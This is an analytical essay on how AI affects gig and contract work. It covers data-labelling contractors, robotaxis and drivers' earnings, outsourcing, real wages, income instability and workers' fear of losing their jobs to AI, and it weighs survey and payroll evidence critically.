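AI companies pay many thousands of people to improve their models, mostly as contractors without guaranteed hours. Driverless taxis have begun to compete with gig drivers, whose work is a common fallback for people who lose other jobs. In several American cities with driverless taxis, drivers' hourly pay fell in 2025, usually by well under a tenth, while it rose elsewhere. There is much less evidence that AI leads firms to replace employees with contractors, and some firms have cut their contractors first.

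### Training AI models

Chatbots learn much of their behaviour from people who write example answers and compare a model's answers. Data labellers used to mostly outline cars and pedestrians in photographs or sort pictures into categories. Now a typical task is to read two answers to the same question, choose the better one and explain why. Expert contractors do harder versions of this work. A doctor might invent a patient with a misleading symptom, write the correct diagnosis and list the points that a good answer must include. The AI company can then use this list, called a rubric, to grade thousands of the model's attempts automatically.

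Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor are among the main suppliers of this labour. Scale recruits through a website called Outlier and Surge through one called DataAnnotation. Applicants who pass a test choose tasks from a queue, and when the queue is empty they usually earn nothing. Mercor, which began as a hiring service, recruits lawyers, bankers, doctors and other professionals for particular projects. All three mostly treat these workers as independent contractors.

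In October 2025 Mercor reported that it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $85 an hour on average and more than $1.5 million a day in total. That comes to about $350 a week for each contractor, or roughly four hours' work. Some were probably between projects, so the others worked more than that. But if everyone earned the average rate, at most about a tenth could have been working full-time.

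Less specialised work pays far less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in 2025 by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and TechEquity, a campaign group, reports a survey of 160 American data workers. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. About a quarter spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and fewer than a third received any pay for waiting. Eight unpaid hours a week would reduce the median worker's effective pay to less than $12 an hour. Fewer than a quarter had health insurance from an employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance.

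The 160 respondents were not a random sample, and people with complaints may be more likely to answer a union's questions. The survey is good evidence that these conditions exist in the industry, but not of how common they are.

In December 2024 a former contractor sued Scale in San Francisco, and in May 2025 another sued Surge. Both alleged that the companies controlled their work as an employer would and owed them an employee's pay and protections. California law makes it hard for a company that sells labelled data to classify labellers as contractors, because it has to show, among other things, that their work falls outside its usual business. The US Department of Labor also investigated Scale's pay practices but closed the case in May 2025. If the workers win, they could claim the minimum wage for unpaid hours, but the companies would not have to give them more tasks.

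The work can also stop suddenly. In July 2025, Scale laid off 200 employees and ended its work with 500 contractors, weeks after Meta bought almost half of the company. In September, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, dismissed about 500 general annotators and announced that it would hire ten times as many specialists. As models improve, fewer people without expert knowledge can correct them, so I expect the jobs that are easiest to get to disappear first.

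None of this evidence shows how many contractors lost a job in the field they now train AI in. A lawyer who grades contracts for Mercor may have lost her job to AI or for some other reason, or she may work at a law firm and grade in the evenings. An average of four hours a week suggests that many do it for extra income. Companies like Mercor hold applicants' CVs, so they could count how many were out of work when they applied and check whether that share has risen fastest in professions where AI can do most of the work. They would still have to ask why those applicants had left their last jobs.

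### How many robotaxis there are

An office worker who loses her job can start driving for an app without any expertise, but AI can now do that work too. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city. Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix, 300 in Austin and 200 in Atlanta (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The data firm YipitData estimates that robotaxis took about 15 percent of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix, according to *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on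 the Russian technology site iXBT.

California's regulator collects better data. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses them to show that Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50 percent more than a year earlier, but rides in the third quarter as a whole were 3 percent lower than in the second, partly because Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months. Its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, which may mean that the fleet has grown faster than demand.

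### What has happened to drivers' earnings

The most detailed American figures come from Gridwise, a company whose app gig drivers use to track their earnings. Three of its reports compare cities that have robotaxis with other places. The Rideshare Guy, a website for drivers, summarised the 2025 report. Gridwise (2026) published the next in January, and Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* extends the data to the second quarter of 2026.

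| Report | Measure | Cities with robotaxis | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Hourly pay | Down 3.8 to 6.9% in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix | Up 1.0% in places without robotaxis |
| January 2026 | Trips per hour | Down 5.3% | Down 2.6% nationwide |
| January 2026 | Hourly pay before costs and tips | Down in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco | Up about 2% nationwide |
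| Latest, over two years | Platform's fee as a share of the fare | Down 17.6% | Up 6.9% in the rest of the country |

The gap in trips per hour was small. A driver who used to make 20 trips in ten hours would have lost about half a trip more than the average American driver. The gap was larger in Los Angeles, where trips per hour fell by nearly 10 percent.

These comparisons resemble a difference-in-differences analysis, but with only five cities it's hard to rule out other local causes, and Gridwise acknowledges in its latest report that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in the market. According to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, gig workers' earnings fell in 12 of 15 large American metropolitan areas in 2025, and at least seven of those 12 were outside Gridwise's robotaxi group.

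The latest report seems to show the opposite in San Francisco, which has the largest Waymo fleet. The median passenger paid $16.95 for a trip in both 2024 and 2026, while the platform's fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64. Drivers earned 16 percent more per quarter. The apps may have cut their fees to keep enough drivers to compete with Waymo on waiting times. If so, competition from robotaxis has helped the drivers who remain.

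But average quarterly earnings can also rise because casual drivers quit. Suppose a city has five full-time drivers who each earn $10,000 a quarter and five part-time drivers who each earn $2,000, an average of $6,000. Robotaxis arrive, two part-timers quit, and each full-timer's earnings fall to $9,500. The average among the eight remaining drivers is now about $6,700, or 11 percent higher, although nobody earns more. Average quarterly earnings also rise if drivers work longer hours. Hourly pay is therefore the better measure, but it still leaves out people who have stopped driving.

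Los Angeles has had no such increase. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports Gridwise data showing that drivers there have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. In Atlanta, a drivers' union has told the city council about lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits since Waymo's launch in June 2025, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). Some experienced drivers in Austin reported losing 30 to 40 percent of their earnings, far more than the average fall that Gridwise measured. Such reports can show how badly some drivers have done, but the drivers who have lost most have the strongest reason to come forward.

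### Do robotaxis take passengers from drivers?

YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo* offers some evidence that not every Waymo trip replaces a ride with a human driver. In the earlier example of crowding, robotaxis cut drivers' earnings by taking their fares. YipitData used email receipts to follow regular Uber customers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate among people who had started using Waymo and people who never had. The Waymo users' total rides across Uber, Lyft and Waymo rose by 11 percent.

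At face value, most of the Waymo users' rides with the service were extra. However, the sample included only 268 Waymo users, and they were unusually heavy users of ride-hailing. Without Waymo, their Uber trips might have increased, for instance because they had started going out more. In that case Waymo did take fares from Uber drivers, even though the two groups' Uber trips fell by similar amounts.

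### Taxi drivers in Wuhan

The best measurement of a robotaxi service's effect on drivers comes from Wuhan in central China, where the technology company Baidu began charging for fully driverless rides in 2022. Yu and colleagues applied difference-in-differences to more than 200,000 daily records of taxi drivers' incomes and estimated that robotaxis reduced the average driver's daily income by 10.9 percent in the short run.

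The researchers also surveyed taxi drivers, who reported longer hours, more stress, lower job satisfaction and more interest in finding another job. If hours rose, hourly income fell by more than 10.9 percent. For example, a driver whose income fell from 400 yuan for ten hours to 356 yuan for eleven would earn 19 percent less per hour.

A loss of 10.9 percent is large for a small fleet to cause. Fortune (2024) described Baidu's fleet as a fraction of the size of Wuhan's taxi fleet, which employed about 24,000 drivers. Robotaxis can have a disproportionate effect if they work long hours in the busiest districts or charge very low fares. But the estimate would be too high if ordinary ride-hailing apps were also gaining customers in the same areas or months that robotaxis spread.

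At the end of March 2026 several of Baidu's cars stopped working, and the company suspended paid rides across Wuhan. In November it was still running road tests to prepare for a phased return, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu in *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). The suspension makes it possible to check whether robotaxis caused the earlier loss. If they did, taxi drivers' incomes in Wuhan should have recovered in spring 2026 relative to those in similar cities where the service kept running.

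### Uber's warning

Uber warns in its policy paper *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (June 2026) that autonomous vehicles could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run", including those who use the apps as a flexible safety net. An Irish Times column, *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (September 2026), quotes this warning and discusses the loss of a safety net for people who have fallen out of the formal labour market.

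Uber's paper reports that in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Waymo runs its own app, Uber drivers spent less of their time with passengers in 2025 and earned less per hour. Earnings held steady in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where passengers can book robotaxis through Uber. The paper concludes that "hybrid" networks of drivers and robotaxis are better for workers.

This comparison is weak evidence for hybrid networks. Waymo has far fewer cars in Austin and Atlanta than in the two Californian cities, so a smaller effect would be expected there anyway. Phoenix is the better test because robotaxis have a similar share of the market, and Gridwise recorded a fall in hourly pay there. Gridwise's data are not limited to Uber, which may explain the difference.

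Uber also has a commercial interest in hybrid networks, because Waymo competes with it directly in California. Stenlund (2026), in *Ubers helomvändning*, reports that Uber has been working with American trade unions to slow the introduction of robotaxis and wants rules requiring platforms to use human drivers as well. Still, Uber depends on recruiting drivers and gains little by telling them there will be less work, so I take that part of the warning seriously.

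The paper estimates that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers, because most drivers work part-time while a robotaxi is available nearly all day. Figures from other sources make this plausible. If Waymo has about 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, 357,000 rides a week is about 170 per car, or 43 for each of the four drivers. A driver working 20 hours a week would match that with just over two rides an hour. At Uber's ratio of four drivers per car, the two fleets do the work of some 8,400 mostly part-time drivers. Fewer people than that will have lost their work if some of the rides would not otherwise have been taken.

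Forecasts of the longer-run effect vary widely. The GMB, a British trade union, heard at its 2026 conference that robotaxis put more than 300,000 private-hire drivers' jobs at risk, according to Morning Star's *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer* (2026). That figure is close to the total number of drivers who could be affected and does not estimate how many will be. S&P Global, in a projection cited by Gridwise, does not expect robotaxis to overtake human drivers in American ride-hailing until about 2041. It also estimates that robotaxi services will need to charge about $1 a mile to make a profit at scale, compared with about $3.25 for a human-driven ride today. Fares that low would attract many new passengers, but human drivers could hardly match them.

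### Losing the fallback

Part-time drivers are the most exposed. Globally, 61 percent of Uber's drivers and couriers work fewer than 20 hours a week on the app. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum*, Uber paid 8.8 million people a total of $20.8 billion in the second quarter of 2025. That is an average of about $180 a week each, and losing it matters most to someone who has just lost another job.

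Ride-hailing gives some idea of how a new service affects existing drivers. In *Driving the Gig Economy*, Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues found that low-earning taxi drivers were more likely to leave the trade after apps such as Uber reached their city, while high earners mostly stayed. Both groups lost earnings in cities that did not limit the number of taxis. The losses were smaller or absent in more heavily regulated cities.

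They also found that people who had lost other jobs considered ride-hailing a much more attractive fallback than driving a taxi. Ride-hailing took work from some drivers and gave it to others, including many newcomers, but robotaxis don't need drivers, so they provide no driving jobs for people laid off elsewhere.

Robotaxis create some jobs. Former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars (Landymore, 2026). Fortune (2026) describes gig workers who are paid to close doors that passengers have left open, sometimes after searching for the car for an hour, and others who earn up to $80 for towing one. A depot job could be more secure than driving, but closing doors is basic gig work. Uber's staff expect the new jobs in maintenance, remote support and fleet management to absorb only a minority of the drivers affected.

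Rules that protect drivers could lead companies to replace them sooner. Where a city requires platforms to fund benefits from fares, a ride with a human driver costs more, so a robotaxi saves the operator more money. Uber makes this argument and has a financial interest in it, since it pays for those benefits. But the argument follows the same logic as the task model, in which firms gain most from automation where labour is expensive.

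### Replacing staff with contractors

Robotaxis mostly compete with people who are already contractors, but another worry is that AI helps employers turn permanent jobs into contract work. Jacobin's *AI Is Contributing to the Gigification of Work* makes this argument from the left. It includes an interview with Devvin, who owns a technology consultancy. He described start-up founders who build an app with a chatbot, find that it doesn't work well enough for customers or investors, and hire someone on Upwork to fix it. A firm that once needed a small team of programmers may therefore need only AI and an occasional freelancer.

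This repair work is a plausible example of work that AI has moved outside the firm, but the founders had never employed programmers. Some would have had no product without AI, and in those cases the repair job is additional work for a freelancer. We could count it as replacing employment only if we knew that similar founders used to hire staff.

Large companies have sometimes cut contractors first. In April 2025 the chief executive of Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, told staff that the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, instead began recruiting people in 2025 to answer customers remotely, under an arrangement that its chief executive compared to Uber. It did so after saying that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. According to Bloomberg, Klarna wanted the new workers to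 replace agents it had already outsourced, so the work may have become less secure, but the agents being replaced were not Klarna's employees.

Employers' plans have been a poor guide to what happened later. In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020*, 41 percent of the companies surveyed planned to use more contractors for specialised tasks, and 43 percent expected technology to reduce their workforce. But in the American tax records described earlier, there were fewer contractors outside the platforms in 2023 than in 2018. The survey covered large companies in many countries, so it doesn't describe the same firms as the tax records, but a general shift on the scale of those plans should have been visible in them.

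Staffing data don't show a switch from staff to contractors either. Employment at American temporary agencies fell by about a fifth between its peak in 2022 and the middle of 2025, so it is unlikely that many firms were replacing employees with agency staff during those years. The fall doesn't mean that AI made agency work less attractive, since agencies had grown quickly after the lockdowns and firms usually let temporary workers go first when business slows. ADP's finding that self-employment fell in the year to September 2025 suggests that few firms were replacing employees with freelancers either.

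An article in Jacobin argues that employers have always looked for ways to cut labour costs, and that excitement about AI gives them a new excuse to replace stable jobs with gig work. This argument is consistent with AI itself having had so little visible effect. Subcontracting in the technology industry is older than chatbots, and contract workers at Microsoft were already forming a union in the late 1990s.

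Suppose a bank closes a call centre with 200 employees, cites AI in its announcement and signs a contract with an outside firm. If the firm uses 180 agents to answer the same calls, the bank has outsourced the work and used AI as an excuse. If the firm needs only 40 agents because software now handles the rest, AI displaced 160 jobs and made the other 40 less secure. The announcement would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, we would need the contractor's staffing levels and the number of calls that people still answer, which companies rarely publish.

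If employers everywhere were using AI as an excuse to replace staff with contractors, contract work should have grown whether or not the technology performed well. The available figures show no such growth, although data after 2023 are limited. Employers can also use AI as an excuse to dismiss people without replacing them, or to make the remaining staff work harder, and a count of contractors would not show either.

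## Pay, income swings and the reasons people take extra work

Many people take extra work for reasons that don't involve AI, such as low pay in their main job, higher prices or hours that change every month. Gig workers' incomes vary more than employees' do, but ordinary hourly jobs also pay a different amount in most months. Workers fear losing their jobs to AI, but nobody seems to have tested whether that fear leads them to take second jobs.

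### Pay and prices

Hourly pay in the United States rose 3 percent in the year to November 2026, while prices rose about 3.7 percent (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). A worker whose pay went from $30 an hour to $30.90 would have needed $31.11 to buy the same things. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called the wage growth the lowest in over five years.

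The table shows changes in average hourly pay after inflation. The first five figures come from BLS, and the last is derived from the increases that Rainey reports.

| Twelve months to | Change in real hourly pay |
| --- | --- |
| December 2021 | −2.4% |
| December 2022 | −1.7% |
| December 2023 | +0.8% |
| December 2024 | +1.0% |
| December 2025 | +1.1% |
| November 2026 | −0.7% |

The largest falls in real pay came almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. Real pay then grew for three years while AI use spread, and fell again in 2026. By November 2026, an average hour's pay bought roughly 2 percent less than at the end of 2020. But average pay was unusually high at the end of 2020 because many low-paid workers had lost their jobs in the pandemic and no longer counted in the average.

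NTD's *Inflation Dampens Household Purchasing Power Despite Brighter 2026 Outlook* (2025) cites a JPMorganChase Institute estimate that the median real income of Americans aged 25 to 54 was growing by 1.6 percent in October 2025, about as slowly as in the weak recovery of the 2010s. For workers below management level, the average hourly wage adjusted for consumer prices was no higher in 2018 than in 1973, although other price indexes show some growth. Earlier automation probably widened the pay gaps between groups over part of that period, but the stagnation began decades before language models.

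In official figures, multiple jobholding rose from 2023 to 2025, when real pay was growing, and fell slightly in the year to November 2026, when real pay was shrinking. Second jobs are harder to find when hiring is slow, as it was in 2026. People may also respond to price rises long after they happen. In October 2025, 58 percent of adults said that price changes over the past year had made their finances worse, according to the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), although average pay had been rising faster than prices.

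### What a second job is for

At the end of 2025, nearly 16 percent of people applying for jobs on Indeed already had more than one job, according to the company's research arm, Indeed Hiring Lab. The official rate of multiple jobholding among all workers was between 5 and 6 percent. The two figures aren't comparable because Indeed's covers only people who started at least one application that month.

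Suppose 50 of every 1,000 workers have two jobs, and half of them are looking for another job. Of the 950 with one job, 14 percent, or 133, are also looking. Of the 158 job seekers, 25 (16 percent) have two jobs, compared with 5 percent of all workers.

Indeed's method could also misclassify some people. It counts someone as a multiple jobholder if their profile shows jobs at different employers that overlap for at least two months, so a cook who moves to a new restaurant and forgets to enter the date he left the old one could appear to have two jobs.

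In the month before people take on a second job, they start about three times as many applications as the average Indeed user. Indeed Hiring Lab sees this as a sign of financial pressure, perhaps from reduced hours, an unexpected expense or pay that lags behind prices. But most people apply for more jobs than usual shortly before they find one. A better comparison would be with people about to replace one job with another. If they also start about three times as many applications as the average user, the figure is weak evidence of why people want a second job.

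Job applications drop sharply when people start a second job and climb again after about six months. This is slightly stronger evidence of need, because the extra job may not bring in enough for some people, though others may be looking for one job to replace both.

The kinds of jobs also fit the idea that people need more hours. Almost 17 percent of these job seekers work in food preparation and service, and the most common combination is the same job for two employers, such as nursing assistant. Nearly 5 percent list a gig platform such as Uber or Upwork among their employers. That share roughly doubled between 2018 and 2023, then levelled off and fell slightly through 2025. People don't always list gig work on a profile meant for employers, so the true share is probably higher. Even so, the profiles show no sign that gig work among these job seekers grew faster as AI improved.

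Many people with more than one job are well paid, as the Richmond Fed's figures on family income and education showed. But a good salary doesn't rule out money trouble. An engineer might teach an evening class because he enjoys it or because he has a loan to pay off.

*Pulse Points* (Chege and Cepa, 2025) used a 2024 survey by the Financial Health Network, an American nonprofit, and found signs of financial trouble among people who do gig, freelance or odd jobs alongside a regular job. These side workers were more likely to have a degree than people with only traditional jobs, and more of them had good credit scores (83 against 76 percent). But 41 percent had more debt than they could manage, compared with 31 percent of the others. This difference remained after Chege and Cepa accounted for income, age and education.

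The side workers were also more likely to have faced a financial shock or a big bill in the previous year (69 percent, compared with 49 percent of people with only traditional jobs). The survey's list includes car repairs and medical bills, but also buying a home, so one person might drive at weekends to pay for an operation and another to furnish a new house. Only 166 people in the survey had this kind of side work, so the percentages are rough.

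### Need and choice in gig work

In 2024, when the Federal Reserve's household survey last asked about gig work in detail, 20 percent of adults had earned money from gigs in the previous month, according to its *Employment and Gig Work*. That definition of gigs includes selling one's old clothes. Only 9 percent had done short tasks such as odd jobs or deliveries, and 4 percent had found such tasks through an app or website. Seventy percent of people doing gigs spent less than five hours a week on them, and 21 percent called them their main job.

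| Share who agree | People selling or renting things out | People doing tasks through an app or website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It lets me work flexible hours | 48% | 78% |
| I wish the pay was more consistent | 46% | 61% |
| Without it, I would have trouble making ends meet | 27% | 41% |

App workers were more likely to value the flexibility and more likely to depend on the money. The two often go together. A single mother may choose delivery work because she can stop in time to collect her children from school, and still be unable to pay the rent without it.

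The Federal Reserve's household survey can't show whether more people have come to need gig work since ChatGPT's release. According to the Gig Economy Data Hub's *Survey of Household Economic Decisionmaking (SHED)*, the Federal Reserve asked about gigs from 2016 to 2021, dropped the questions for 2022 and 2023, and brought them back in 2024. Some of the wording had changed by then, and the report on the 2025 survey has no gig section.

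University of Michigan-Flint's *Flexibility and Security* (2026) surveyed residents of Genesee County, Michigan, whose main city, Flint, has been losing factory jobs for decades. It found that 22 percent of respondents had at some point earned money through gig apps or websites. Of these, 53 percent called the income "nice to have", 17 percent called it important and 29 percent called it essential.

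Only 6 percent of the Flint gig workers had left another job or cut their hours when they started gig work, so few seem to have given up ordinary jobs for the apps. But the figure doesn't measure how many had been displaced, because it wouldn't include a factory worker who lost his job in March and began delivering meals in May.

The Michigan Metro Area Communities Study's *Genesee County Toplines* (2026) reports that 1,021 people took part in the survey, after invitations went to 880 existing panel members and 6,000 randomly chosen households. Only about 220 of the participants had done gig work, so the percentages above have a margin of error of up to 7 points either way.

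Workers who depend most on gigs tend to be worse off. In *Hardships increase as households rely more on gig work*, Brugger, Nixon and colleagues (2025) compared low-wage workers by the share of household income that came from gigs, looking at signs of distress such as unpaid bills, not having enough food, taking payday loans and selling blood plasma. The University of Michigan's *Not all gigs are equal* (2026) describes a study of American families from 2003 to 2019 that separated informal self-employment, such as gigs and odd jobs, from formal self-employment and business ownership. The informal group had lower pay, worse health and less stability.

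These comparisons don't show that gig work made people poor. The Washington Examiner opinion article *No, gig work isn’t driving poverty — it’s saving taxpayers billions* (August 2026) made this point about a GAO report on app workers' heavy use of public assistance, arguing that people run short of money first and then turn to the apps. The tax and bank records above support that order of events, because people often start gig work when their other income falls. But the records don't show that gig pay is enough to live on. Someone can be poor when she starts delivering and still be poor two years later, and Jackson's study of laid-off workers suggests that this happens to some of them.

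### Pay that changes every month

A permanent job doesn't guarantee a steady income. *Earnings Instability* (Ganong, Noel and colleagues, 2025) uses payroll records and deposits into Chase bank accounts to study month-to-month changes in pay among Americans who stayed with the same employer. The payroll records ran from 2010 to 2023 and covered two to four million workers at any one time, according to Chicago Booth.

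For hourly workers, who make up about 60 percent of the American workforce, pay typically changed by 9 percent from one month to the next. In one month out of four, it changed by at least 21 percent. For someone who usually takes home $3,000 a month, that is a typical change of $270, and at least $630 in one month out of four. Hourly rates rarely changed, so most of the swings came from changes in hours worked. Salaried workers' pay seldom changed, and when it did, the cause was usually a bonus or commission.

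JPMorganChase Institute's *Earnings instability* (2025) shows how far hourly workers' pay in a given month differed from its median over the previous three months:

| Change in pay | Share of months |
| --- | --- |
| Down more than 30% | 3% |
| Down 10 to 30% | 12% |
| Down less than 10% | 27% |
| No change | 10% |
| Up less than 10% | 29% |
| Up 10 to 30% | 14% |
| Up more than 30% | 6% |

Ganong and colleagues looked for signs that workers wanted their hours to vary, which would mean the swings did them little harm, and found few. Unpaid leave was too rare to explain the changes, childcare didn't seem to drive them, and regular seasonal patterns explained little. Roughly half of a typical worker's swings came from changes in the total number of hours the firm needed. Scheduling added more, since a manager can divide the same total differently from month to month.

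To measure the harm from unstable pay, Ganong and colleagues studied people who changed employers. When someone moves to a firm where everybody's pay swings more, the extra instability comes mostly from the firm. This helps separate the effect of unstable pay from workers' own preferences, since people who like irregular hours may also spend irregularly. After such moves, each additional 10 points of instability in pay led to 2.3 additional points of instability in spending, and the effect was stronger for people with little money in the bank. Hourly workers were also more likely to quit firms where pay swung more.

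They estimate from these results that a typical hourly worker would give up 4 to 11 percent of income to have a salaried worker's stability. If a claims clerk on a salary of $3,500 a month lost her job to AI and found an hourly warehouse job that paid the same over a year, the less stable pay would, by this estimate, be as bad for her as a cut of $140 to $385 a month. Annual tax records, which much of the research on displaced workers relies on, would show no loss.

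Earlier bank data suggest that income was already this unstable before generative AI. JPMorgan Chase's *Despite Economic Growth, Financial Volatility Remains for Most American Families* covers six million accounts from 2013 to 2018. The average family's income was more than 25 percent above or below its usual level in five months of an average year. This hardly changed over the period, even though real wages grew and unemployment was low. The income measured includes benefits, tax refunds and other income as well as pay. Greig (2018), in slides from the JPMorgan Chase Institute, attributed only 14 percent of the monthly swings in labour income to people changing, losing or starting jobs.

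Surveys find less instability than bank and payroll records do. CEPR's *Addressing Income Volatility Would Help Millions of Workers* reports that employers vary the schedules of about two thirds of hourly workers from month to month. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey, only 16 percent of all workers said that their schedule varied with their employer's needs. The Federal Reserve figure includes salaried staff, and some hourly workers may not think of their schedule as variable if they work the same days every week but sometimes lose overtime.

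In the Federal Reserve survey, the share of adults whose income varies at least occasionally from month to month rose from 28 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. In the 2025 survey, 11 percent of adults had struggled to pay bills in the previous 12 months because their income varied, about the same as in 2024. These figures are consistent with AI having harmed some groups, but not with a large rise in unstable income across the country.

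### Whether gigs smooth income or add to the swings

In the same 2025 survey, 58 percent of self-employed people had incomes that varied, compared with 28 percent of employees. Twenty-two percent of the self-employed and 10 percent of employees had struggled with bills as a result. In each group, that is a little over a third of those with varying incomes, so the self-employed were more likely to struggle mainly because more of them had unsteady incomes.

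In Chege and Cepa's survey, income varied for 40 percent of people whose main job was gig, freelance or similar work, 30 percent of people who did such work on the side and 24 percent of people with only traditional jobs. Side gigs may make income less steady, or people with unsteady wages may be more likely to take them.

The effect of a side gig on income swings depends on when people do it. In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker's hours fall in February. If she drives for an app only in that month, the extra pay makes up for some of her lost wages. If she drives every weekend, but passengers are also scarce in February because the local economy is slow, her income from both jobs falls at the same time.

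| Month | Warehouse pay | Total if she drives only when short of hours | Total if she drives every weekend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,500 |
| February | $2,400 | $2,900 | $2,600 |
| March | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,400 |
| April | $3,200 | $3,200 | $3,800 |
| Gap between best and worst month | $800 | $300 | $1,200 |

Driving only in February cuts the gap between her best and worst months by more than half. Driving every weekend widens the gap, but she has more money every month than she would from the warehouse alone. A researcher who measured only the size of the swings would conclude that weekend driving had made her less secure.

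The drivers Koustas studied fit the first pattern, because they used ride-hailing to make up for lower pay in their main jobs. A former office worker who drives full-time has no wage to fall back on in a slow month, so her income swings come from the app work. If AI moves people from salaried jobs into full-time gig work, the figures for the self-employed are a better guide to their incomes than the figures for people with a side gig.

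### Fear of losing a job to AI

In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20 percent, with 25 percent among people who used AI at work and 18 percent among those who didn't. Answers varied widely, and 53 percent of the non-users and 40 percent of the users put their risk below 5 percent. The researchers ran six rounds of the survey from December 2024, but they put this question to workers who didn't use AI only in the last round, in March 2026.

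A 20 percent risk of losing a job to AI over two years is a little over 10 percent a year. In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, workers put their risk of losing a job for any reason at 13 percent over the next year. Together, the answers would mean that AI accounts for most of the risk workers see, and that share seems too high. The surveys were more than a year apart, and their questions had different wording. People also often guess badly when asked for a percentage.

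Hartley and colleagues then used a difference-in-differences design to check whether job adverts and layoffs had changed in exposed occupations since ChatGPT. For every 10-point increase in AI adoption predicted by an occupation's exposure score, adverts fell by 2.7 percent and the share of workers who became unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points, but neither result was statistically significant.

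This rules out mass layoffs, but much smaller harm is still possible. About 1.1 percent of workers move from a job into unemployment in a typical month, and the margin of error allows a rise of up to 0.37 percentage points, or about a third. The advert data end in February 2025 and the layoff data in November 2025. Adverts fell significantly, by 11 percent, when the researchers switched to a score based on how people use Anthropic's AI. They trust that result less because firms that are already cutting costs may adopt AI faster, which would make AI look responsible for cuts that were coming anyway. Layoff rates also don't capture the drop in hiring of young people that the payroll studies found.

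The workers' forecast could still come true. People who answered in March 2026 were predicting what would happen up to March 2028, while the layoff data cover past layoffs.

Fear of layoffs can change behaviour even if the layoffs never happen. Hartley and colleagues cite studies in which workers who expected to lose a job spent less or changed how they looked for work. Taking a second job would be another way to prepare, and signing up for a driving app costs very little. But neither their paper nor those studies test whether fear of AI leads people to take second jobs.

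News reports have linked AI to side jobs without testing the link. The South China Morning Post's *‘It’s exhausting’: Singapore’s young workers cling to side hustles to survive AI* (2026) reports that almost a third of Singapore's workers say they need income beyond a full-time job. It describes Adele Lee, a personal assistant at a financial advisory firm, who sells second-hand clothes online three evenings a week and makes about S$500 a month on top of a salary of almost S$4,000. AI could affect office jobs like hers, but she says she does the extra work because she doesn't want to worry about bills.

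A repeated survey could separate fear of AI from financial need as reasons for taking extra work. Researchers would ask the same workers every few months about their fear of AI, their bills and any extra work, then check whether people whose fear had risen were more likely to start a side job than people with similar finances whose fear had not. They could also show a randomly chosen half of the workers a forecast of AI's effect on their occupation. If more of that half than the other half then signed up for extra work, the forecast would be the likely cause.

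## Telling AI apart from other causes

American employers have hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI since 2022, but higher interest rates, cutbacks at technology firms after a hiring boom, and partly remote work at many offices may also have affected those jobs. When researchers adjust for these changes, the gap between exposed and other jobs usually shrinks, in some tests by half, and in one large set of hiring records it nearly disappears. These tests cover employment and hiring, and nobody seems to have run them on second jobs or gig work, where the spread of gig apps and changes in employment law are also possible causes.

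### The pandemic hiring boom

Office work held up better than most work in the pandemic. In the ADP payroll records, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that it has since lost about 30 points by the same measure. The first 13 reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took the most exposed jobs below their pre-pandemic position relative to the least exposed.

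Exposed jobs had returned to that earlier position by November 2022. If firms had only been correcting for overhiring, the decline should have stopped around then, but it continued for more than three years. This argument isn't conclusive, because an overstaffed firm may need years to shrink if few people leave, and departures have fallen since 2022.

The CPS shows no clear decline among young workers in exposed occupations before ChatGPT. Dominski and colleagues found a fall of 0.7 percent between 2018–19 and 2021–22, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 7.9 percent for 2023 to 2026. They avoided starting any main comparison in 2020 or 2021. In spring 2020, unemployment rose by about 16 points in the least exposed quarter of occupations and 5 points in the most exposed, so a comparison starting then would make the recovery of in-person jobs look like a decline in office jobs.

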